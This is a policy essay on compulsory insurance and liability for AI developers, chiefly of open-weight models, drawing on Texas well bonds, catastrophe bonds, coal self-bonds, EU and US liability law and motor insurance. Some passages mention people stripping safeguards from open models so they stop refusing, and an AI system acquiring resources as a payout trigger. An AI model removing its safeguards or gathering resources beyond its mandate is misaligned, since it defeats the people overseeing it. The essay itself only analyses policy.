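The best evidence on how these rules work comes from Texas. Oil and gas companies have to plug their wells when production ends, but many small operators went out of business without doing so, leaving the state to pay for plugging these "orphan" wells. A law passed in 2001 required every operator to provide financial assurance. Under the current Texas Natural Resources Code, operators can provide a bond on a single well, a blanket bond on all their wells, or the same amount in cash or a letter of credit. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on the operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

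The state assigns each operator a month to renew its licence, and the rule applied from the operator's first renewal after February 2002. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this natural experiment to compare companies that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. Most of these businesses were very small, and a fifth earned less than $27,000 a year.

Many of the smallest operators left the industry. Boomhower, in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, estimates that 14.9% of all operators left in the year of the change, compared with between 6.7% and 9.2% in each of the four years before. From the year before the change to the year of the change, the share leaving rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. Output at the smaller four-fifths of companies fell by about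 5%. Boomhower found that most of this output moved to larger companies with better environmental records, which took over the wells. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

Pollution fell too. Operators leaving the business orphaned about 3 wells a month after the change, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, almost entirely among small operators. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain, because he could not reliably match the records to individual companies. They also start from June 2001, when the law passed, although operators didn't need bonds until the following March. Operators may have improved early to get a better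 price on their bonds, but something else could have contributed.

These bonds were small compared with the cost of the clean-up, covering only a sixth of what Texas spent on it in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). A limit that is too low has no effect in the worked example, but modest bonds seem to have had a considerable effect in Texas. This is probably because bonding companies can refuse customers as well as charge them more, and a refusal puts a bad operator out of business whatever the size of the bond. Refusals may also have shut out some good operators. Supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rule argued that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price (Texas House Research Organization, 2003).

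The comparison with AI is limited. Bonding companies could look up an oil operator's record and learn from thousands of wells. When a small driller gave up, a larger one could take over its wells, whereas a laboratory that can't get cover may not publish its model, and others lose whatever good it would have done. Well bonds are more useful as a warning about blanket cover. On federal land, an operator can cover all its wells in a state with one bond of at least $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Adding a well doesn't raise that minimum, though officials can ask for more. Utah has since limited blanket bonds for operators likely to leave orphaned wells and raised the amount for companies with more wells at risk, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A single bond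 for all of a developer's models would have the same weakness, because the tenth release would cost no more to cover than the first.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers also need protection against the largest disasters, and some get it from investors through catastrophe bonds. The insurer sets up a separate company (a special purpose vehicle), which sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. Investors receive a high yearly payment, the coupon. If a disaster meets the contract's terms, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, the vehicle releases the money to the insurer and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the vehicle already holds the money, the insurer does not have to rely on investors to pay after a disaster.

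AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds and suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence. The coupon each developer pays would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional return of four to six times that, so the total annual cost would be 10% to 14% of the cover. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The hope is that the market would grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

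Prices like these are far above the fair premiums in the worked example. If the 1% chance of disaster applies to one year, the same formula gives a coupon of 5% to 7%. That is $25 million to $35 million a year on $500 million of cover, and $100 million to $140 million on $2 billion, which is at least as much as the start-up owns. The high price does strengthen the incentive to take the $5 million precaution. If the index registered the precaution and the coupon fell in proportion, the developer would save $19 million to $26 million a year on a $500 million bond. That would be enough to persuade it to take the precaution, whereas a fairly priced policy of the same size was not. If the index did not register the precaution, the developer would save nothing.

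The contract also has to define the event that triggers payment. If payment depends on a court awarding damages, it will be accurate but slow, and it won't come at all if the court holds only the person who altered the model liable. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment. But someone has to observe the event, and developers can't monitor copies of their models on other people's computers. Contracts could instead pay out when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set level. This avoids disputes about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

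Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But an AI disaster big enough to trigger a payout would probably also lower the price of technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against those shares. It also argues that if nobody bought AI bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. However, the lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not know how to estimate the risk.

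### Companies that insure themselves

Large companies often prefer to rely on their own money, but this can fail, as it did in American coal mining. Since 1977 federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond for the cost. States could accept a self-bond, the company's own promise to pay, from companies that passed tests of financial strength. In 2015 and 2016 three of the largest producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and agreed to a priority claim of up to $61 million in the bankruptcy, about 15% of that amount. The companies kept mining, which spared taxpayers most of the bill, but the self-bonds had given the state little protection. The companies had passed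 the tests when coal was profitable, and the fall in coal prices that bankrupted them also took away most of the value of their promises.

An AI developer would be in a similar position after a disaster involving its model, because its customers and investors might leave just as the claims arrived. A financial test on release day can't detect this risk.

A developer can insure itself more formally by setting up its own insurance company, called a captive, and paying premiums to it. Unlike a self-bond, a captive may hold real money under the supervision of an insurance regulator. But its losses still come out of the developer's own wealth, and the people who price the risk ultimately answer to the people taking it. Trout wants the law to bar pure captives, which insure only their owners, as part of a requirement limited to catastrophic risks. His view that AI companies are overconfident and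 racing for market share strengthens the case for a ban, since the people running a captive are likely to share the developer's opinion of its model.

One objection to compulsory insurance is that a company able to pay for the harm doesn't need an outside insurer. In Shavell's analysis, such a company already has the right incentives, and his insurance rule exempts it. In the worked example, an uninsured developer with more than $2 billion saves $15 million by taking the precaution. If the law makes it buy full cover from an insurer that can't verify the precaution, it saves nothing by taking it, so the requirement makes the release more dangerous. There is a precedent for letting such companies go without an outside insurer. US airlines can meet their insurance minimums by setting aside enough of their own funds, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview on the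 Effective Altruism Forum. Those minimums are low, though, at $20 million per aircraft for people and property on the ground.

The objection is right that a captive can protect victims if the developer really sets the money aside. A captive holding $2 billion that its owner can't borrow back would protect them better than a self-bond or a capital test. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether outside insurers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If they can't, a ban would weaken the incentives of the developers best able to pay. If they can, lawmakers could still allow captives if each passes a substantial share of its risk to independent reinsurers, who would then have their own reasons to examine the model.

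## Defining which releases, developers and harms are covered

The value of a developer's insurance to victims depends on the liability rule, whether the insurer is a captive or an outside company. If a court would not hold the developer responsible for a stranger's misuse of its model, an insurer could sell the developer $2 billion of cover for very little. The developer would then meet the insurance requirement without making victims any better off.

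A panel advising California on AI suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they do. In their response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that companies might escape liability through gaps in the law, safe harbors, federal pre-emption or weak enforcement. The price of insurance would then stop tracking the risk, even in a state that required companies to buy it.

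### How the liability rule changes the premium

In the worked example, the start-up has to buy $2 billion of cover. The $5 million precaution cuts the fair premium from $20 million to $5 million if the insurer can verify that the precaution was taken. This assumes a court would hold the start-up liable. If the harm always comes from a stranger's misuse of the model, the result depends on the liability rule.

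| Liability rule | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Does the start-up take it? | What victims of a disaster receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for a stranger's misuse | $0 | $0 | No | Nothing |
| Negligence, if courts treat the precaution as part of proper care | $20 million | $0 | Yes | Nothing, because the start-up was careful |
| Negligence, if courts do not | $0 | $0 | No | Nothing |
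| Strict liability | $20 million | $5 million | Yes | $2 billion |
| Strict liability, if victims can trace one disaster in four to the model | $5 million | $1.25 million | No | $2 billion in one case out of four |

A negligence rule gives the start-up the strongest reason to take a precaution that courts recognise, because taking it removes the whole premium. But the rule doesn't encourage other precautions, and victims of disasters that still happen receive no compensation.

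Strict liability avoids both problems if victims can identify the model. The precaution saves the start-up $15 million multiplied by the share of disasters that victims can trace, so it pays for itself only if that share is at least a third. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to attribute harm to a particular AI system and its developer. This is plausible when an agent on a company's servers breaks into a network, but much less so when someone has asked a downloaded model questions at home and then deleted it.

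Trout gives another reason to prefer strict liability. In practice, courts judge negligence largely by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain by bringing the worst companies up to the usual standard, but it might lose by raising that standard, because its other customers would then owe more in damages.

Lawmakers could also channel liability, which means making one party liable for the harm and protecting everyone else in the chain from claims. Trout (2024) proposed this approach, borrowed from nuclear power, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developer of a frontier model would be solely and strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Without channelling, one disaster could lead to claims against the developer, the company that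 fine-tuned the model, the website that hosted it and the business that used it. An insurer covering several of them would have to hold money back for each. With a single liable party, insurers could put all their capacity behind one policy.

Channelling liability to the original developer would answer the objection that the person who altered an open-weight model is usually impossible to find or has no money. But complete channelling would also protect someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards and published the result. The international nuclear conventions let the operator recover what it paid from an individual who caused the damage on purpose, and an AI statute would need the same exception. Channelling would not help victims who can't tell which model the attacker used.

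OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes nearly the opposite approach, recommending that governments require developers, hosts, businesses and users each to secure the systems they control. If liability followed the same lines, a developer of open-weight models would be liable for little after release, because it would no longer control the model. Compulsory cover would then be cheap for the releases that most worry its supporters.

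### When the harm is a crime

Many of the disasters people fear from open-weight models, such as a poisoning or a cyberattack, would be deliberate. Liability policies usually exclude intentional harm, but the exclusion depends on what the policyholder intended. In the standard American general liability policy, it applies only to injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", so if a terrorist uses a published model, the harm is still an accident from the developer's side.

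The closest comparison is with firearms makers. In 2012 a gunman deliberately killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, had not intended the killings, but nine families sued over the way it had marketed the rifle. They settled in 2022 for $73 million. Remington had gone bankrupt by then, and four insurers paid the money.

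Such payments are rare mainly because gun makers are seldom liable. A 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their products. The Sandy Hook families relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break sales and marketing laws. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same law to block Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson. Requiring gun makers to buy insurance would therefore do little for most victims of shootings, and an AI law that required insurance but shielded developers from claims would have the same problem.

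If a developer's own tests show that its model can help someone make a weapon, the insurer may argue that the developer "expected" the harm and that the policy therefore excludes it. Gopal and colleagues wanted developers to be liable only where there was evidence that the risk was known. Unless the law defines the exclusion narrowly, the evidence that makes a developer liable could also let its insurer refuse to pay. This would matter less under a surety bond, because the surety normally pays the victim and then seeks repayment from the developer.

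Insurers can also rely on other exclusions. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a gun maker's insurers did not have to cover lawsuits brought by cities, because the policies excluded injuries from the company's products once they had left its premises. Harm from a published model almost always happens away from the developer's premises. Trout expects nearly all existing policies held by AI developers to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes lawmakers have in mind. The war exclusion could matter even in peacetime if a foreign government's hackers used the model. A law that sets only a minimum amount of coverage would let insurers exclude the harms it was written for, so the law also has to list the exclusions it forbids.

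### The law in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. After a correction in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Germany's new law therefore applies from 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Models on the market before that date stay under the old rules.

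The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model given away for free can still be covered, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The exemption would probably apply to a university that publishes a model for research but not to a company that publishes one to attract customers. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product may still be liable, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

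It is less clear whether a file of weights is a product, and courts have not yet settled the question. The directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers but say that "the mere source code of software" is information, not a product. Weights are not source code, but they are also not a complete AI system without the software needed to run them.

If weights do count, several rules favour victims. A developer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm, and a disclaimer in the model's licence has no effect against an injured person. But the developer can argue that the model was not defective when it was published and became dangerous only after someone altered it. The victim would then have to argue that safeguards anyone can remove were a defect from the start. Most countries also let manufacturers argue that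 nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although Finland's draft law does not, according to Inside Privacy.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. A hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its computer systems after an attack. Insurance that covered only this liability would leave out much of the damage from a large cyberattack. If the liable company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special fund, preferably one that taxpayers do not finance.

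In October 2020 the European Parliament went further and asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. These rules would have put most of the duty on those who run the systems, but the Commission never proposed them. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove, and only promised a later review of whether strict liability and insurance were needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the Parliament now want new liability rules, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*,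 Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

Italy has acted on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it easier for people harmed by AI to prove what caused the harm and lets them sue the liability insurer directly. A direct claim is useful when an insured developer is insolvent or hard to reach. The UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but does not expect to report until late 2027.

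### The law in the United States

American courts have mostly not yet decided when an AI developer is liable for what its system does, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* Liability is clearest when executives understood the risk in advance. It is harder to establish when a stranger misuses the system, because under negligence law a deliberate crime often breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. The link generally survives if the likelihood of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A plaintiff could argue that this applies to a developer that published a model after its own tests showed it could help an attacker.

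Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may be less useful to AI companies because their models help create the content. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* attributes this view to Moody's.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts already have a suitable rule for advanced AI in strict liability. American law imposes it for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro thinks advanced AI qualifies because nobody can eliminate its risk to digital infrastructure.

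Applying strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to open weights would be difficult. Courts are reluctant to call an activity ultrahazardous if many people engage in it, and using open-weight models has become common. The traditional rule also covers accidents set off by someone else's carelessness but is less clear about deliberate acts. *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) is a helpful precedent on that point. Thieves in Alaska had blown up a store of explosives in 1973 to hide an earlier theft, and the state's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable for damage to buildings up to two miles away. Those companies had locked the explosives up, whereas open-weight developers publish their models. But everyone recognises that explosives are dangerous, and a court may not see a file of weights in the same way.

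Congress could settle whether developers are liable for misuse of their models. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. A statute on compulsory insurance would be safer if it created the liability itself. Otherwise the first insurers would have to set premiums by guessing what courts will decide, and a single ruling for a developer could make the requirement nearly worthless.

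### Deciding which models need cover

Developers need to know before release whether the rule applies to them. AI safety laws already define dangerous models, though mostly to decide who must publish safety plans and report incidents. These laws use computing power, revenue and the size of the possible harm as criteria.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to measure. California's SB 53 of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much computing it has used, so it can plan its insurance before training ends. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. Outside estimates put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2024, at only a few times 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model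 on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and gain much of its ability with far less computing. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered some distilled models for this reason.

Measured capability is closer to what insurers care about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. A rule based on capability would cover a small but dangerous model and leave out a large, harmless one. However, test results depend on how hard the testers try, and they would have to test an open-weight model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. Computing power could serve as a first filter, with tests for models above a fairly low threshold and for any model distilled from one that needs cover.

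Revenue is a poor test of which developers should have to carry insurance. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes sense for paperwork that small companies would struggle to complete. An insurance law with the same threshold would cover the companies best able to pay for harm and exempt a start-up with $100 million in revenue.

Definitions of harm can decide which models need insurance, or what the insurance must pay for. SB 53 addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, through means such as a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This is a reasonable way to identify the models that need cover, but limiting the insurer's payments to incidents of that size would be a mistake. If the start-up's model caused $900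 million of damage and killed nobody, the start-up could pay at most $100 million and the insurer would owe nothing. The policy should start paying once the developer's own money runs out.

The wording also determines whether harm from misuse is covered. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, harm by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the person's act was a foreseeable result and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions suit closed models, whose developers can monitor users and close accounts. The main way to prevent misuse of open weights is not to publish them, and lawmakers would have to say whether that counts as a reasonable step.

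### Altered models and late discoveries

People who download a model often publish their own versions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports more than 151,000 versions of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Requiring a separate insurance policy for each would end most of this work, even though most versions add nothing dangerous. But exempting all of them would let someone add a dangerous ability to a harmless model and publish the result without insurance.

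European law offers two tests for when someone who modifies a product becomes responsible for it. Under the Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. Where no specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product in a way its maker had not foreseen. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance on the AI Act, a company that alters a model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

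Removing safeguards takes very little computing, so the person who does it would not need cover under the Commission's test. The original developer should therefore insure against it. Such removal is also foreseeable, since CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop refusing requests. A person whose further training pushes a model past the capability threshold for the first time should need a separate policy. In cases between these two, both insurers may deny responsibility, and a rule that the original developer's insurer pays first would at least keep victims out of the dispute.

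A model can also prove more dangerous than its tests suggested, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. If the developer published it without insurance, a regulator can then demand cover, but it cannot make the developer withdraw copies already downloaded, and insurers have no reason to sell cheap cover for a known danger. To reduce this problem, the law could set the threshold below the level that causes concern and require testers to use the best tools available. It could also require developers just under the threshold to buy a small policy, with cover that increases if the model is later judged more dangerous.

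The Product Liability Directive leaves open whether developers of open weights remain responsible for safety updates after release. A manufacturer stays responsible for missing safety updates while the product is within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. A victim could argue that a developer of open weights never loses control because it can always publish a new version. The developer would answer that it can't make anyone install the update. If courts accept the victim's argument, the insurer's risk will last long after release.

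### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout describes two versions of a compulsory insurance law and expects the broad one to achieve very little. It would cover many developers, and the businesses that use their models, for all kinds of harm. It would require about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude whatever they like. Trout thinks several insurers would compete and learn what to charge by waiting for claims, while the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own). Policies would exclude catastrophic risks, or insurers would pay them little attention because they were a small part of each policy. Most of the remaining small accidents are probably already insured.

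Trout's preferred version of compulsory insurance applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, but it requires at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers need a strong credit rating and can't exclude biological or chemical weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. They would have so much money at risk on so few customers that waiting for claims would be too expensive, so they would have to study the models in advance. Trout accepts that the market would probably not supply this much cover unless the government intervened.

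The narrow list of harms suits open-weight models, but the choice of developers doesn't. Trout wants to cover the companies at the frontier because he thinks overconfidence and competition make them careless. By his own test, most of them could pay $20 billion, and several keep their best models closed. Smaller companies are less able to pay, and his rule might miss them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute. If the rule applied only to the newest and strongest models, an open-weight model could reach a dangerous level a few months after a closed one and need no insurance, because stronger models had since come out. A rival's better model doesn't make it less dangerous, so a rule for open releases should use a fixed level of capability and cover developers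 of any size whose models reach it.

### Checking for cover before publication

Texas could enforce its bonding rule because oil operators already had to renew a licence every year. AI developers need no licence to upload a model, so the law would have to add a check before release. A developer could file its insurance certificate with a regulator, which would confirm the cover with the insurer and issue a number to publish with the model. Fines would do little to deter a company with few assets, since it might be unable to pay them, which is presumably why Gopal and colleagues proposed criminal penalties.

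Platforms such as Hugging Face could check the certificate number before listing a model. They already receive the files, and a few platforms handle much of the traffic. They could not test every upload, but they could ask how much computing power was used to train the model and whether it was derived from a more capable one, then hold back any file that needed a certificate and had none. Similarly, under the Product Liability Directive, if no manufacturer, importer or representative in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. This rule can extend to online marketplaces, though it probably does not cover a site offering free downloads. An insurance law could make a platform liable if it hosts a covered model without proof of insurance.

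Determined developers could avoid the platforms. In 2023 Mistral released its first model by posting a link to a file-sharing network, and people spread Meta's LLaMA over the same kind of network within days of its limited release to researchers. No central host could have blocked either set of files. Regulators could still penalize Mistral, which published under its own name, but they could do little about an anonymous uploader, and no insurer would cover one. Training a highly capable model takes a lot of money and hardware, so anonymous releases are more likely to be altered copies or stolen weights than new models. The original developer's policy could cover harm from both.

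Foreign developers are harder to cover. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face does business in the United States and could refuse to list an uninsured Chinese model, but users could get it from a Chinese site. If American developers had to pay for insurance and Chinese ones didn't, more users might switch to models whose developers are beyond the reach of American courts, which would leave victims worse off.

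The Product Liability Directive makes the importer or the manufacturer's European representative liable when the manufacturer is abroad. With a free download there may be no importer, because users fetch the file themselves. Cloud companies are easier to reach, and Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms run open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for paying customers. The law could let them offer a covered model only if its developer has insurance or they insure it themselves, which would shift part of the duty toward those who use models. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to buy insurance, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model on private hardware.

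### The cost to open development

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Compulsory insurance would add to the cost, and developers would have to pay for it before earning anything from the model, which those that give their models away may never do.

Supporters of open weights say several benefits would be lost under a strict insurance rule. Hospitals and governments can run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company. Any firm with servers can offer the model, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute points out. The companies that signed the July letter defending open weights argued that publication helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need tools as strong as the attackers'. Their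 best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to finish investigating the July break-in. Under such a rule, it might not have had a strong enough model.

A capability threshold would remove most of the cost of compulsory insurance, because the great majority of published models could not cause a catastrophe and their developers would need no cover. The remaining cost would fall on a small number of releases, and the debate would be about whether those are worth the risk. Developers of these models could also offer them as closed products for several months before publishing the weights. Monitored use would give the insurer some evidence about the model and give defenders time to prepare, which should lower the premium, but the public would get the weights later.

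Exempting developers by size or status is harder to defend. The Product Liability Directive in effect exempts universities and charities that work outside any commercial activity, which makes sense for ordinary software. But a dangerous model is no safer because a charity published it, and a charity is less able than a company to pay for the harm. Companies might also fund an exempt charity to release their riskiest models.

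Trout suggests that if smaller developers must insure, the amount could scale with their level of activity. This works for cars and aircraft, which cause more accidents the more people use them. It is harder with open weights, because a developer can't count the copies and a single copy could cause a disaster. Scaling by revenue has the same flaw as a revenue threshold. It also weakens the incentive to take precautions, since the start-up in the worked example skips the precaution if the required cover is below about $567 million.

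A better way to help small and non-profit developers is to leave the amount of cover unchanged and pay a fixed sum towards the premium from public funds. Suppose the government gives a university laboratory $5 million towards the $2 billion policy in the worked example. The grant covers the whole premium if the laboratory takes the precaution, but leaves it to find another $15 million if it doesn't. If the government instead paid three-quarters of any premium, the precaution would save the laboratory only $3.75 million, which is less than the precaution costs. The laboratory would then save money by skipping it, and taxpayers would be subsidising a more dangerous release.

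## Deciding whether developers or users must insure: motor and aviation

The main proposals for AI would require the developer to insure, whereas motor and aviation law puts that duty on whoever operates the machine. Drivers and airlines must have cover before they use a vehicle or aircraft. A carmaker may owe damages for faulty brakes, and an aircraft maker for a design fault in a plane it sold decades ago, but the law generally lets both decide how much insurance to buy.

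Requiring drivers rather than carmakers to insure makes sense. Drivers decide how fast to go, cause most accidents and often couldn't pay for them, whereas the few companies that make cars usually could. Like a carmaker, a developer of open-weight models loses control of its product once someone else has it, which suggests putting the duty to insure on the people who run the model. But many developers, like many drivers, couldn't pay for accidents, and a state can make users insure only if it can find them.

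### The duty on car owners

Massachusetts passed its compulsory motor insurance law in 1925. Two bills introduced in 1919 were already based on the idea that drivers owe the public protection against injuries and that the state should make them provide it, according to Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*. Few drivers bought cover voluntarily. *Compulsory Insurance*, a 1926 report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, estimated that about a quarter of America's 20 million vehicles were insured.

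From 1927, vehicle owners in Massachusetts needed proof of cover for at least $5,000 per injured person and $10,000 per accident to get number plates. They could instead provide a surety bond or deposit $5,000, but Blanchard found that hardly anyone did. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without cover for death and injury to others. British law now sets no upper limit on that cover. Massachusetts now requires $25,000 per person, five times the 1927 figure, although prices have risen nearly twentyfold.

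Unlike an ordinary policy, the Massachusetts policy required the insurer to pay victims even if the policyholder had lied to get the cover or broken its terms. The insurer could then reclaim the money from the policyholder, though Blanchard noted that it couldn't always collect. An AI law would need the same rule, because otherwise victims could get nothing if a developer had hidden a bad test result from its insurer. The insurer would rarely recover much from a start-up, so it would have a strong reason to check the tests itself.

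The law also required an insurer that refused or cancelled cover to justify its decision to a board of appeal if the owner objected (Constable, *Compulsory Automobile Insurance*, 1927). The insurer had to give 15 days' notice of a cancellation and send a copy to the registrar of vehicles. The Texas bonding companies could turn down an oil operator without having to justify it. A board of appeal could suit AI if it accepted reasons based on a particular model, such as poor test results, but rejected a general unwillingness to insure AI. It would be of little use if no insurer understood the models well enough to give a reason.

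### How motor insurers set prices

The first premiums in Massachusetts were partly guesswork, because no American state had claims data from a compulsory scheme. According to Constable, the insurers' rating bureau started from the 1924 average claims cost of $16.75 per private car and proposed adding 5% for the upward trend and 15% for the effect of the new law. The state's insurance commissioner rejected both increases and cut the 1924 figure by 5%, though he allowed more for expenses.

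In the old data, owners of cheap cars had cost insurers much less than owners of expensive ones. The bureau thought this was partly because injured people settled for less when they knew the driver couldn't pay, and it expected the gap to shrink once everyone had insurance. Cheap cars also had fewer claims, so lower settlements explain only part of the difference. But they suggest that compulsory cover can raise the cost of claims even if people drive the same way. The first AI insurers would face the same problem if they used claims against uninsured developers as a guide.

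The bureau planned to adjust premiums to each owner's record. In 1954, however, The Harvard Crimson's *Insurance Gerrymander* criticised Massachusetts for still ignoring drivers' accidents when setting premiums, a defect that lawmakers had arranged to correct in 1956. For almost 30 years, the scheme compensated victims but its premiums did little to encourage care, because a reckless driver paid the same as a careful neighbour with a similar car.

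Motor insurers look at accidents and traffic convictions at renewal, and some offer a discount to drivers who install a device that records speed and braking. A bad driver often has a few minor collisions or fines before a serious crash, so the insurer can raise the price or decline to renew before then. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent record, because it doesn't see most of what people do with copies of the model. Refusing to renew the developer's policy would not take those copies out of use.

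### Compulsory insurance and traffic deaths

Critics warned from the start that insurance would make drivers careless. The best-known test of this is Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003; journal version 2004). It uses data on the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made insurance compulsory.

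Comparing deaths with the share of uninsured drivers would be misleading, because people might buy insurance when their roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked at the change in that share caused by the new laws. They excluded states and years with no-fault rules because many states had introduced those rules at the same time as compulsory insurance. Under no-fault rules, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and the right to sue is limited.

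Compulsory motor insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Checking for insurance when owners registered their cars reduced the share by another 1.7 points, while checking after an accident made no clear difference. Each one-point fall in the uninsured share raised traffic deaths by about 2%, which Cohen and Dehejia attributed to drivers taking less care once an insurer would pay. They also found that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%.

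These figures imply that a typical law raised deaths by about 5%. Yet when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear increase. The estimate was slightly negative over the whole period and positive in the years around each law's adoption, but neither result was statistically significant. They suggested that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. This is plausible, but it conflicts with their method's assumption that the laws affected deaths only by getting more people insured. They argued that the extra care would make their main estimate too low.

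Another reason for caution is that the method in effect divides the law's impact on deaths by its impact on the uninsured share, so the result is hard to rely on when the law has no clear impact on deaths. The main estimate also lost statistical significance when the analysis covered only the years around each law. The measure of uninsured drivers came from insurance claims, so it partly reflected how often each group crashed. A later study, *On the Road Again*, found that states that raised their minimum cover between 1982 and 2006 had higher death rates, which is consistent with the main estimate but may have other explanations.

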